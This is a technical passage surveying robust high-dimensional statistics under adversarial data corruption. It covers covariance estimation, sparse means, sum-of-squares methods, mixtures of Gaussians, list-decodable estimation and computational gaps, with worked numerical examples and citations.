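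The certificate lemma does not avoid this problem, because it holds only if the original clean sample was stable, and the user never sees that sample. In the example with ε = 0.04, the top eigenvalue was no more than 1, yet the mean was off by 0.2. If the inliers' variance along v had been close to 1, outliers at distance 5 would have raised the top eigenvalue well above 1. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the proof uses only the lower limit in the variance condition, which fails in this example because the inliers' variance along v is 0.01.

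A large top eigenvalue can also mislead, because a minority of genuine records can cause it. Suppose 10,000 people's records are all accurate, with 9,600 centred at 0 and 400 centred at distance 5 in some direction, and variance 1 within each group. The true mean is at 0.2 along that direction, and the variance there is 1.96. A filter designed for a variance of 1, with ε set to 0.04, will treat most of the 400 records as outliers and return a mean close to 0. The filter tested on European genetic data made this kind of mistake when it removed real people's records along with the artificial points.

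The estimate is 0.2 from the true mean, which is no worse than the √ε guaranteed for data with bounded covariance, but it now describes only the majority. The analysis of the filter limits how many genuine points it is likely to delete, here to 3εn = 1,200, but not how many of them come from the same group. The filter could delete an entire minority making up 12% of the data without exceeding that limit.

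A better algorithm cannot solve this using the values alone, because an adversary could have fabricated 400 identical records, in which case 0 would be the right answer. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as where each record came from. If the records carry reliable group labels, the user can estimate each group's mean separately, but this makes the smaller group easier to attack. An adversary who can replace 4% of the 10,000 records could replace every record in a group of 400.

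## What besides the mean can be estimated robustly?

A covariance matrix is an average, so methods for estimating means can also estimate covariances. For data with mean zero, the covariance matrix Σ is the average of xxᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢxⱼ. An algorithm can treat each xxᵀ as a point with d² coordinates and estimate the mean of those points. Both groups that published fast algorithms in 2016 did this. Later work estimated means with few nonzero coordinates, means of data with unknown covariance, and mixtures of several Gaussians.

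### Covariance as a mean

Subtracting points in pairs removes the mean, which is rarely zero in real data. If x and x′ are independent points from a distribution with covariance Σ, then (x − x′)/√2 has mean zero and the same covariance. An outlier corrupts the pair it belongs to, so the corrupted fraction can double from ε to 2ε.

The usual measure of error is relative. Multiplying Σ by Σ^(−1/2) on both sides turns it into the identity matrix I, and the same operation puts an estimate Σ̂ on the same scale. The relative Frobenius error is

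‖Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2) − I‖_F,

the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the difference. The relative spectral error is the largest relative error in the variance along any one direction. If an estimate is 1% too high in all of 10,000 directions, its spectral error is 0.01, but its Frobenius error is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The Frobenius error reflects how far apart the distributions are as a whole. The total variation distance between two Gaussians with mean zero is at most a constant times the relative Frobenius error. In this example the distance is about 0.28, although no single direction shows much difference.

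The filter cannot be applied directly to the matrices xxᵀ, because it requires an estimate of how much genuine matrices vary, and that depends on the covariance being estimated. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², the square x² has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴. A reading of 20 gives x² = 400, which is 282 standard deviations above the mean of x² if σ is 1, but only about 2 if σ is 10.

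The same circularity appears in d dimensions. Any weighted sum of the entries of xxᵀ has the form xᵀAx for some symmetric matrix A, and for Gaussian data its variance is 2‖Σ^(1/2)AΣ^(1/2)‖_F². We can avoid this circularity by using an upper bound on Σ, which also bounds the variance for every A because the variance can only grow when Σ grows.

### From a rough bound to an accurate estimate

Diakonikolas and Kane describe an iteration that starts from a rough bound and improves it:

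1. Take twice the sample covariance of the corrupted data as the first upper bound on Σ. Outliers can raise the sample covariance enormously, but a small share of replacements cannot halve it.
2. Rescale the data by the current bound. The tables now have bounded covariance, so a robust mean algorithm can estimate their mean with an error of order √ε times the current bound.
3. Use this estimate and its error to compute a smaller upper bound, and go back to step 2.

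Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, outliers have inflated the first bound to 100, and ε = 0.01. If the constant in the error is 1, each estimate is off by at most a tenth of the current bound, so each round replaces a bound B with one of at most 1 + 0.2B. The bound falls from 100 to 21, then to 5.2, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.3, and the error is then about 0.13. An adversary who puts the outliers farther out can force only a few more rounds, because each round divides the bound's excess over 1.25 by about five.

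The iteration ends with a relative Frobenius error of order √ε. It needs only a bound on the fourth moments of the clean data in terms of their covariance, so it isn't limited to Gaussians. For Gaussian data, a second iteration does better. Once the error has fallen to some δ, the algorithm knows the covariance of the tables to within order δ, and it can rescale them to make this covariance close to the identity. It also knows that the tables have exponential tails, since they consist of products of Gaussian coordinates. Another round of robust mean estimation then gives an error of order

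√(εδ) + ε log(1/ε).

The first term is the geometric mean of ε and δ, so it is smaller than δ whenever δ is above ε. Repeating the step therefore reduces the error until the second term dominates. The final relative Frobenius error is O(ε log(1/ε)), or about 0.15 for ε = 0.05 if the constant is 1. The best possible error is of order ε, but there is evidence that no fast algorithm can reach it under strong contamination.

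The logarithm comes from the tails, as it did for means. A fraction ε of a squared Gaussian's values can lie at a distance of order log(1/ε), rather than √log(1/ε) as for the Gaussian itself, so an adversary can hide outliers that far out.

The required number of points is of order d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, because there are now d² coordinates to estimate. With d = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is 4 million points, compared with 40,000 for the mean. The first analysis by Diakonikolas and colleagues required d³/ε² points, or 400 million here. They later improved this to d²/ε², which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

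Computation is also harder because the covariance of the tables has d² rows and d² columns, or 100 million entries for d = 100. A later algorithm described by Diakonikolas and Kane runs in roughly d^3.26 time, almost as fast as the best known way to compute the ordinary sample covariance of that many points.

### Learning a whole distribution

A Gaussian's mean and covariance determine it, so an algorithm can learn the whole distribution by estimating Σ from pairs of points, rescaling the original data to make their covariance close to the identity, and then estimating the mean. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the learned Gaussian is within total variation distance O(ε log(1/ε)) of the true one, while the theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues has the slightly larger bound O(ε log^(3/2)(1/ε)). Both bounds hold in any dimension. Any probability computed from the learned Gaussian, such as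 the chance that all 100 coordinates stay within given limits, is off by at most the total variation distance.

The 2016 algorithms also work for data whose coordinates are independent and each equal to 0 or 1. A coordinate that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the unknown mean again determines the variance that the filter needs. If no coordinate is almost always 0 or almost always 1, the error is O(ε√log(1/ε)). Otherwise it is O(√(ε log(1/ε))). *Robust Learning in High Dimension* (Jia, 2024) added a polynomial-time algorithm for points from a standard hypercube that an unknown affine map has stretched, rotated and shifted. This problem is an important case of independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals. The algorithm's error in total variation distance is asymptotically optimal.

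### Covariance without Gaussian data

The second iteration relies on an exact relation between the second and fourth moments of a Gaussian. It fails if the clean data have other fourth moments, even if their tails are just as light. Novikov (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians*, obtained the same error of O(ε log(1/ε)), from about d²/ε² points, for elliptical distributions. A point from such a distribution is

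x = μ + ξAU,

where U is a random direction, ξ is a random positive length independent of U, and A is a fixed matrix that stretches the result. Gaussians are elliptical, and so are distributions with much heavier tails, such as the multivariate Cauchy, which doesn't even have a mean.

Novikov's algorithm first subtracts points in pairs to remove μ, then projects each difference onto a sphere around zero. The projection cancels the random length, so the genuine projected points have the same distribution as if they had come from a Gaussian with the same A. Heavy tails no longer matter, and no outlier can be farther from zero than the genuine points. The algorithm makes a rough estimate from the projected points, uses it to rescale fresh data, and refines the estimate in two more stages.

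Without the length, the algorithm recovers only the scatter matrix AAᵀ, which is the covariance up to an unknown scale factor. That is enough to find the directions of largest variance. Estimating the scale requires an assumption about the tails.

Projecting onto the sphere also distorts the variances. After rescaling, the distortion is of order 1/d in each direction and 1/√d in Frobenius error, and this distortion must be smaller than the error from corruption. The Frobenius guarantee therefore requires ε to be at least a constant times (log d)/√d. Even if that constant were 1, a corruption fraction of 5% would require almost 50,000 dimensions. The spectral guarantee only requires ε to be at least of order (log d)/d, which is below 0.001 for 10,000 dimensions.

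### Covariance from fewer points

Many uses of a covariance matrix require only a small spectral error, meaning that the estimated variance is roughly right in every direction. For example, if the estimate is within 50% of the true variance in every direction, rescaling the data by it reduces the condition number κ to at most 3, however uneven the original variances were. An estimator of the mean whose error grows with √(εκ) is then much more accurate.

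With unlimited computing time, about d points are enough to estimate the covariance with a small constant spectral error. Fast algorithms used to need about εd² points. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi, 2025) reduced this to about d for sub-Gaussian data, provided that ε is somewhat below 1/√d. Its algorithm guarantees a spectral error of at most ½ and runs in time about (n + d)^2.87 with the fastest known matrix multiplication.

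The algorithm looks for pairs of points with a large inner product (the sum of the products of their coordinates). Suppose d = 10,000 and the clean data have variance 1 in every direction. The inner product of two genuine points is typically about √d = 100 in size. If a share ε of outliers adds 1 to the variance along some direction, they must lie about 1/√ε from the mean along it, so their inner products with each other are about 1/ε. The outliers therefore stand out at ε = 0.001, where these inner products are about 1,000, but look like genuine points at ε = 0.01, where they are about 100.

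Outliers can also have large components in other directions, which may hide some of these inner products. Duchi and colleagues prove that enough outliers still have a large inner product with at least one other outlier. The algorithm collects all the points with large inner products, finds the direction in which they contribute the most variance, and randomly deletes points far out along it. As with the filter for means, each round deletes more outliers than inliers on average. The method fails completely when ε is above order 1/√d.

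Fewer points can also be enough if the user already knows something about Σ. *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints* (Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov, 2026) studies Gaussian data whose covariance lies in a known star-shaped set. A set is star-shaped if it has a centre from which the straight line to any other member stays inside the set. One example is the set of matrices whose off-diagonal entries are mostly close to zero.

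The covariance matrix Σ can also be estimated robustly when it is known to belong to a given set. For ε up to 1/32 and variances between fixed limits, corruption provably causes an unavoidable Frobenius error of order ε, unless the set itself is smaller than that. An estimator that compares candidate matrices at increasingly fine scales achieves a corruption error of order ε log(1/ε). Its sampling error depends on how many clearly different matrices the set contains near any one member, so a more restrictive set requires less data. Without restrictions on Σ, the number of candidates is exponential in d², so these results show what accuracy is possible but don't provide a fast algorithm.

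### Means with few nonzero coordinates

Restrictions on the mean can also reduce the amount of data needed, and fast algorithms exist for this case. Suppose only s of the mean's d coordinates are nonzero and we don't know which, as when a treatment changes the activity of a few genes. If the data are clean and Gaussian with identity covariance, about s log(d/s)/ε² points are enough to estimate the mean with error ε. The estimator computes the sample mean, keeps the s coordinates largest in absolute value, and sets the others to zero.

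Outliers can harm this truncated mean only by shifting the data along a sparse direction, one with few nonzero coordinates. A filter therefore needs to check the variance only in sparse directions, and in principle it needs no more points than estimation from clean data does. But with d = 10,000 and s = 10, there are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose the nonzero coordinates, and no fast method is known for finding the sparse direction of largest variance in general.

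Diakonikolas and Kane describe an algorithm, published by Balakrishnan, Du, Li and Singh in 2017, that solves an easier problem instead. Let Σ̂ be the sample covariance. The variance along v is vᵀΣ̂v, which is also the trace of Σ̂vvᵀ. If v has length 1 and at most s nonzero coordinates, the matrix H = vvᵀ has these properties:

- It has no negative eigenvalues, and its trace is 1.
- The squares of its entries add up to 1.
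- The absolute values of its entries add up to at most s.

The algorithm maximises the trace of Σ̂H over all matrices with these properties, except that the squares may add up to less than 1. This convex relaxation allows extra solutions to make the set of solutions convex, and a computer can solve it efficiently. If the maximum is close to 1, no sparse direction has excess variance, and the truncated mean is accurate. If the maximum is large, the algorithm uses the best H to find outliers and reduce their weight, even when H does not correspond to any single direction.

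The extra solutions increase the number of points needed, because no permitted H should give a large value on clean data by chance. With about s² log d/ε² points, every entry of the clean sample covariance is within order ε/s of the corresponding entry of the identity. The absolute values of the entries of H sum to at most s, so these deviations change the trace by at most s × ε/s = ε, up to a constant.

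With d = 10,000, s = 10 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants, the algorithm needs about 370,000 points. The problem without corruption needs about 28,000, and an algorithm that ignores sparsity needs 4 million. The advantage over ignoring sparsity disappears once s² log d exceeds d, which happens here at about s = 33. Evidence suggests that fast algorithms cannot avoid the factor s².

A later filter avoids solving the relaxation. It examines the O(s²) entries of Σ̂ − I that are largest in absolute value. If these are too large overall, it uses them to build a quadratic polynomial that takes unusually high values on outliers, and removes points based on those values. If they are small, it only has to check a few coordinates for a sparse direction with excess variance. This filter has the same order of error as the relaxation and is much faster.

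### Bounding moments with sums of squares

When the covariance is unknown, higher moments can help detect outliers that can't be detected from the variance. In the earlier example with ε = 0.04, the filter missed outliers at distance 5 because the variance along their direction, v, stayed below 1. But the fourth moment about the mean along v is about 21, and a Gaussian with variance at most 1 has a fourth moment of at most 3. To stay under that limit, the outliers would have to be at a distance of at most about 3, where they shift the mean by at most about 0.12 instead of 0.2.

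The top eigenvector gives the direction of largest variance, but no comparable calculation finds the direction of largest fourth moment. The sum-of-squares method instead looks for a short algebraic proof that the fourth moment is small in every direction at once.

Take four points at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Along the direction v = (a, b), the average of (v·x)⁴ is a⁴ + 6a²b² + b⁴. Subtracting this from 2(a² + b²)² gives

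2(a² + b²)² − (a⁴ + 6a²b² + b⁴) = (a² − b²)².

The right side is a square, so it is never negative. Since a² + b² = 1 for a direction of length 1, the fourth moment is at most 2 in every direction. This algebra proves the bound for all of the infinitely many directions without checking each one.

A computer can find such proofs by solving a semidefinite program. A polynomial of degree 4 is a sum of squares exactly when its coefficients can be arranged into a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, where each row and column corresponds to a product of two coordinates. With 100 coordinates, this matrix has 5,050 rows. For a proof about eighth moments, the rows correspond to products of four coordinates, and there are more than 4 million of them.

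To estimate a mean, the method searches for (1 − ε)n points with a short proof that their k-th moments are bounded, and returns the mean of these points. The earlier calculation for bounded k-th moments shows that deleting any ε fraction of them shifts their mean by at most order ε^(1−1/k).

The chosen points and the clean sample both have bounded k-th moments, and the chosen points include all but about an ε fraction of the surviving inliers. The mean of the points common to both sets is therefore within order ε^(1−1/k) of each set's mean, so the two sets' means also differ by at most this order. This is the optimal order of error for such data, and the argument does not use the covariance.

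There are too many subsets to try one by one, so the algorithm again solves a convex relaxation. The relaxed solution may not correspond to any real subset, but it satisfies every inequality that follows from the constraints by a short sum-of-squares proof. The argument about overlapping sets can be written as such a proof, so its conclusion also holds for the relaxed solution.

The method works only if the clean distribution's moment bounds have short proofs. Gaussians meet this condition, and Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2024 that all sub-Gaussian distributions do too. For distributions with bounded moments and no further structure, even checking the fourth moments of a set of points appears intractable.

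Sum-of-squares methods can also estimate covariances. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives an estimator that achieves the Gaussian error of O(ε log(1/ε)) for certain sub-Gaussian data whose fourth moments match a Gaussian's, after an earlier step has brought the covariance close to the identity. For estimation in spectral error, *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of points needed from about εd² to roughly ε²d² + d. Its method proves that no small share of the clean points contributes much of the variance in any direction.

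With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants and smaller factors, this cuts the number of points from 5 million to about 260,000. It also works in this case, where the faster algorithm of Duchi and colleagues fails because ε is well above 1/√d. But getting close to ε²d² points takes time that grows as a high power of n, and there is evidence that fast algorithms cannot use substantially fewer points.

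### Mixtures of Gaussians

A single Gaussian is a poor model for a population made up of different groups, and a filter that assumes a single Gaussian can discard real data from a minority group. A mixture model accounts for such groups by drawing each point from one of m Gaussians, called components, chosen at random with fixed probabilities called weights. An adversary can still erase or fabricate a component whose weight is at most ε, but this changes the mixture by only about ε in total variation distance.

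The 2016 work already covered mixtures of spherical Gaussians, which have the same variance in every direction. When the components are far enough apart, an algorithm can sort the points into clusters and estimate each component separately. Diakonikolas and Kane describe later algorithms that use higher moments to recover the components at nearly the smallest separation possible. Two Gaussian clusters that each hold a share α of the data overlap very little once their centres are more than order √log(1/α) standard deviations apart. For 100 equal components, α is 1/100 and √log(1/α) is about 2.1.

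Components with different covariances can be distinguishable even if they have the same centre. Suppose one has variance 1 in each of 10,000 directions and another has variance 1.1. Points from the first lie about 100 from the centre and points from the second about 105, each with a standard deviation of less than 1, so distance alone separates them. *Robustly Learning any Clusterable Mixture of Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, 2020) gives an algorithm for all such mixtures with a fixed number of components. It learns each component with an error of order ε, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the overlap between every pair, defined as 1 minus their total variation distance, is no more than a certain power of ε.

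This algorithm uses sum-of-squares proofs that Gaussian clusters have bounded moments and are anti-concentrated. Bounded moments limit how many points can lie far from the center, and anti-concentration limits how many can lie in a slab that is thin compared with the cluster's overall spread in that direction. A false cluster that combines points from a narrow component and a wide one can violate anti-concentration even when both components have the same mean.

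Clustering fails when components overlap substantially, because a point in the overlap could have come from either component. *Robust Learning of Mixtures of Gaussians* (Kane, 2020) gave the first efficient robust algorithm for two arbitrary Gaussians with equal weights. The algorithm requires no separation, and its error in total variation distance is some fixed power of ε. *Settling the Robust Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians* (2020) extended this to any fixed number of components. Its algorithm requires every pair of components to be at least a fixed total variation distance b apart, where b can be small, and the weights to be fractions with denominators of at most a fixed A.

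*Robustly Learning Mixtures of k Arbitrary Gaussians* (Bakshi, Kane and colleagues, 2020) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of arbitrary Gaussians that tolerates a constant fraction of corruption. The algorithm first uses the sum-of-squares method to split the data into groups wherever some components are clearly separated. Components within a group are harder to tell apart, so it estimates their parameters from higher moments. It arranges these moments in a tensor, a table with more than two indices, and breaks the tensor into contributions from the individual components. Bakshi and colleagues developed a decomposition that tolerates the errors corruption causes in the tensor.

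"Polynomial" here means polynomial for a fixed number of components m. The algorithm in *Settling the Robust Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians* needs (d/ε)^G points and achieves error ε^g, where G and g depend on m, A and b. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, d/ε is 10,000, so it would need a trillion points if G were 3 and 10²⁴ if G were 6. A small g is also limiting. With 1% corruption, the error would be 0.1 if g were ½, but 0.63 if g were 1/10, which is too large to reveal much about the true mixture.

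## What can be learned when most of the data are corrupted?

When outliers outnumber genuine points, as may happen in crowdsourcing if most contributors are unreliable, no algorithm can guarantee a single accurate answer. But an algorithm can still narrow the possibilities to a short list that contains an accurate one. The natural quantity to track in this setting is the share of clean data, α = 1 − ε, which is below one half.

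### Five equally plausible answers

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 points come from a spherical Gaussian, so the genuine fraction α is 0.2. An adversary can draw the other 8,000 from four more Gaussians of the same shape, 2,000 from each, with all five centres far apart. The data then form five clusters, any of which could be the genuine one. More data would not help, because even someone who knew the exact distribution of the corrupted data could not tell which cluster is genuine. If each cluster is equally likely to be genuine, an algorithm that returns only four means misses the right one at least a fifth of the time.

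In list-decodable estimation, the algorithm outputs a list of at most m candidates, at least one of which must be within a stated distance of the truth. If only a fraction α of the data are genuine, the adversary can in general build about 1/α clusters that could each be the genuine one, so the list must have at least that many entries. Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced the idea in 2008 for clustering, by analogy with error-correcting codes. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, were the first to apply it to means in high dimensions. Their adversary sees the genuine points and can add arbitrary points, but cannot delete genuine ones. Allowing deletions would worsen their error bounds by a factor of at most 1/√α.

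Points picked at random make an easy but inaccurate list of candidates for the mean. If a fraction α = 0.2 of the data is genuine, 21 random points include a genuine one with 99% probability, but in 10,000 dimensions that point is about 100 standard deviations from the true mean. The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues returns O(1/α) candidates, one of which is within order √(log(2/α)/α) standard deviations of the true mean, or about 3.4 if the constant is 1. In d dimensions, it needs only about d/α points and a bound on the variance in every direction.

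The algorithm gives each data point its own estimate of the mean and forces the estimates to lie within one small ellipsoid. False points can affect the estimates of genuine points only by changing the ellipsoid's shape. If they change it much, they stand out as outliers and the algorithm removes them. The algorithm then groups the estimates into clusters and repeats the process on each cluster.

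### The smallest possible error

If a set of points has a small variance in every direction, its mean is close to the true mean, even if only a share α of the points is genuine. If the mean of the genuine points is a distance D from the mean of the whole set, the genuine points contribute at least αD² to the variance along the line through the two means. So if that variance is at most 1, D is at most 1/√α.

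No algorithm can improve on this order of error when the clean data are known only to have bounded covariance. Suppose each coordinate of each point is independently 2.24 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The points whose first coordinate is 2.24 make up about a fifth of the data, and their variance is below 1 in every direction, so they could be the genuine ones. The same is true for every other coordinate. The means of any two of these groups are about 2.5 apart, so no single candidate can be within 1.2 of both. With 10,000 coordinates, a list with an error below 1.2 would therefore need 10,000 candidates.

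Gaussian data allow a much smaller error. A mean is plausible only if the density of the observed data is everywhere at least α times the density of a Gaussian with that mean. Given several plausible means, we can divide space into regions by assigning each point to the Gaussian with the highest density there. If the means are more than a large multiple of √log(1/α) apart, each Gaussian has at least half its probability in its own region, so each region holds at least α/2 of the data. There can be at most 2/α such regions, or ten for α = 0.2. A list of that length can therefore include a candidate within order √log(1/α) of every plausible mean.

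Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, proved that the following orders of error are optimal for lists whose length is polynomial in 1/α in the Gaussian case, and for any list whose length depends only on α in the other two cases. The errors are in standard deviations and omit constant factors.

| Assumption about the clean data | Optimal error | α = 0.2 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.0001 |
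|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | α^(−1/2) | 2.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Bounded fourth moments | α^(−1/4) | 1.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Gaussian, identity covariance | √log(1/α) | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

The errors do not depend on the dimension, but they grow as α shrinks. Even the best candidate on the list can be more than a standard deviation from the truth.

### The multi-filter

The ordinary filter measures distances from the centre of the data, but when most points are outliers, that centre may be nowhere near the genuine ones. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart therefore introduced the multi-filter, which can split a dataset into two overlapping sets, at least one of which is cleaner than the original. Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard (2020), in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering*, extended it from Gaussians to all data with bounded covariance. With the data scaled so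 that the genuine points have variance at most 1, their algorithm starts with the full dataset as its only set and works as follows:

1. Take a set and find a direction v in which its variance is close to the largest. If this variance is below a threshold of order log²(1/α), add the set's mean to the list of candidates and put the set aside.
2. Otherwise, project the points onto v and find the interval that leaves out a share α/8 of them at each end.
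3. If the points in and around the interval have a small variance, the excess comes from the tails. Reduce the weight of each point outside the interval in proportion to its squared distance from the interval, and keep a single set.
4. If those points have a large variance, choose a threshold t and a margin R. Form one set from the points above t − R and another from the points below t + R.
5. Drop any set whose total weight is below αn/2, where n is the original number of points. Repeat until no sets are left to process.

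Trimming the tails in step 3 removes few genuine points, because the mean of the genuine points must lie inside the interval or close to it. If it were far outside, most of the genuine points would be there too, and they make up far more than α/8 of the set.

In step 4, the two sets overlap because a cut at t without overlap could divide the genuine points in half. If the mean of the genuine points is above t, the first set keeps every genuine point within R of that mean, and if it is below t, the second set does. So one of the sets loses at most a share 2/R² of the genuine points. The algorithm accepts a split only if each set leaves out at least a share 48 log₂(2/α)/R² of all the points. For α = 0.2, the share of all points that this set loses is therefore at least about 80 times the share of genuine points it loses. Following the set that keeps more of the genuine points at every split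 leads to a candidate whose set still has at least three-quarters of the genuine weight.

If the five clusters lie at 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 along v, the algorithm can choose t = 150 and R = 25. One set then has the 4,000 points of the first two clusters, and the other has the remaining 6,000. The sets leave out 60% and 40% of the points, both above the required minimum of 26%. Further splits separate all five clusters.

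If each split produced two overlapping sets almost as large as the original, the number of sets could grow too large. The algorithm therefore also requires the squares of the two sizes to sum to at most the square of the original size. For example, it can split 10,000 points into two sets of 7,000, since 49 million plus 49 million is less than 100 million, but not into two sets of 8,000. The squares of all the set sizes then always sum to at most n². Each surviving set has size at least αn/2, so there can be at most 4/α² of them, or 100 for α = 0.2.

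A permitted split always exists when step 4 requires one. If there were none, the share of points more than a distance s from the median would be at most of order log(1/α)/s². Each doubling of the distance would then add at most about log(1/α) to the variance, and the interval contains only about log(1/α) doublings. The variance would therefore be of order log²(1/α), so the algorithm would have gone to step 3.

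One of the candidates is within order log(1/α)/√α of the true mean, which is optimal up to the logarithmic factor. A final pass shortens the list to O(1/α) candidates by keeping a candidate only if it is far from those already kept. Each candidate is supported by at least αn/2 points, and candidates far apart share few points, so only O(1/α) can remain.

The running time is at most of order n²d/α², up to logarithmic factors, because each branch can take n rounds. Diakonikolas and colleagues expect far fewer rounds on ordinary data. They describe the algorithm of Charikar and colleagues as impractically slow because it relies on the ellipsoid method. At about the same time, Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau gave an algorithm that runs in time nd times a power of 1/α. *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2021) gave an almost-linear-time method.

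### More accurate lists

An algorithm that checks only variances cannot achieve an error below 1/√α, even on Gaussian data. With α = 0.01, genuine points 10 standard deviations from all the others add only about 1 to the variance. But they add about 100 to the fourth moment, which for a standard Gaussian is only 3. The multi-filter of Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart therefore uses polynomials of degree k to check moments up to the 2k-th. This reduces the error to about α^(−1/(2k)), but the running time grows like d^O(k).

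Higher moments also create a new difficulty. The variance of v·x does not depend on the mean of the genuine Gaussian, but the variance of (v·x)² is 2 if the mean along v is 0 and 102 if it is 5. A large variance may therefore come from outliers or from a wrong guess about the mean. Diakonikolas and colleagues solved this with further tests that either rule out a wrong guess or find another polynomial that can split the data.

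A longer list can reduce the error below one standard deviation. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that for Gaussian data with identity covariance, an error of ρ requires a list of length

L = exp(O(log²(1/α)/ρ²)),

and that no shorter list is enough, apart from the constant in the exponent. Before this, it wasn't known whether any list of a length independent of the dimension could achieve such accuracy. Earlier proofs looked for a set of points that overlaps with the genuine ones. That cannot give high accuracy, because it does not distinguish the genuine distribution from a lopsided part of it that contains only a share α of its probability.

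If the constant is 1 and α = 0.2, the list has about 13 candidates for an error of 1, about 32,000 for an error of 0.5, and more than 10^112 for an error of 0.1. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when α and ρ are fixed. But the number of data points it needs grows exponentially with L, so for now the result is mainly theoretical.

### Finding clusters

List-decodable estimation can also separate a mixture into its components. Any component can be treated as the genuine data and the rest as outliers, so the list must contain a candidate near every component's mean. If the components are much farther apart than the error of the list, assigning each point to the nearest candidate then sorts the data by component. For 100 equal components with bounded covariance, each component is a fraction α = 1/100 of the data, and the required separation is about 1/√α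 = 10 standard deviations, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Charikar and colleagues found it surprising that this nearly matches the best fast clustering methods, which assume that every cluster is well behaved. Their method may divide one real cluster among several candidates, which seems unavoidable because an adversary can place a false cluster next to a real one. For round Gaussians, the best earlier fast algorithms needed a separation of about the fourth root of the number of components. The multi-filter with higher moments reduced this to any fixed smaller positive power of that number.

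The same approach can preserve minorities that the ordinary filter discards, such as the group of 400 among 10,000 accurate records in the earlier example. A list-decodable algorithm with α = 0.04 must return a candidate for that group too. But for data with bounded covariance, the guaranteed error is about 5 standard deviations, which is as large as the group's distance from the rest. Only the more accurate Gaussian methods could be guaranteed to tell the two groups apart. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) studies mixtures in which outliers outnumber the smallest groups. It notes that older robust clustering methods could also handle such mixtures if they returned enough clusters, but offer no way to choose settings that give a suitable list size.

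Linear regression is harder. The first list-decodable algorithms for it used the sum-of-squares method. Evidence that the problem is computationally hard then led researchers to study data that arrive in batches, each from one source. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) gives the example of film ratings, where each user rates only a few films and most users may be unreliable.

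### A few trusted points

Charikar and colleagues also introduced semi-verified learning, in which the user has a small trusted sample and a large untrusted dataset. The user computes a list of candidate answers from the untrusted data, then uses the trusted points to choose one. To compare two candidates, the user can project the trusted points onto the line through both and see which candidate is closer to the average of the projections. The chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially with the number of trusted points, so order log m of them are enough for m well-separated candidates. For the five distant clusters, one trusted point would be enough.

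Without the untrusted data, the user would need far more trusted points. The mean of k trusted points has an error of about √(d/k), so in 10,000 dimensions an error of 2.2 requires 2,000 points. For an error of ρ below 1, the result of Chen and colleagues requires about log L/ρ² trusted points. At α = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, that is about 41 if the constants are 1, compared with 40,000 using trusted points alone. However, the algorithm must still produce the list of 32,000 candidates.

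Conversely, a method that needs k trusted points can be used without any. An algorithm can pick k untrusted points at random, run the method as if they were trusted, and add the result to a list. A fraction α^k of such picks contain only genuine points, so about (1/α)^k attempts should include one. With α = 0.2 and k = 3, that is 125 attempts.

*Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) treats semi-verified learning as an extreme case of data in which some points are more likely to be corrupt than others. The user may also be able to choose which points to check. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) shows that choosing points is considerably more powerful than receiving trusted points at random, at least for testing properties of a distribution. In the five-cluster example, checking one record from each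 cluster would identify the genuine one.

### Without trusted data

A user with no trusted data must still supply a lower limit on α. If the user sets α to 0.2 but only 500 of the 10,000 points are genuine, the multi-filter may drop the genuine cluster, because it drops every set with a weight below 1,000. Setting α to 0.05 avoids this, but the adversary can then force a list of 20 candidates instead of five, and 1/√α rises from 2.2 to 4.5.

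The user then needs information from outside the data to choose from the list. Cluster size can't settle the choice, because an adversary who controls 80% of the points can make a false cluster larger than the genuine one. Sometimes the user can avoid choosing. An engineer with five candidate estimates of a part's failure rate can design for the highest, and will overspend if the true rate is lower. If no single decision is acceptable under all five estimates, the engineer has to test some parts.

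## When does robustness make an estimation problem computationally hard?

Some limits on robust estimation apply to every method, because two clean distributions can produce the same corrupted data. Other limits seem to apply only to fast algorithms, because a slow search through all directions does better than any fast method found so far. The table shows three problems with Gaussian data where corruption appears to create this gap between slow and fast methods. It omits constants and most logarithmic factors, and the last two rows assume a fixed accuracy.

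| Problem | Unlimited computing time | Fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, when the adversary can delete points | error ε | error ε√log(1/ε) |
| Mean with only s nonzero coordinates | about s points | about s² points |
| Covariance within a factor of 2 in every direction | about d points | about d² points |

On clean data, simple fast methods do as well as slow ones in all three cases.

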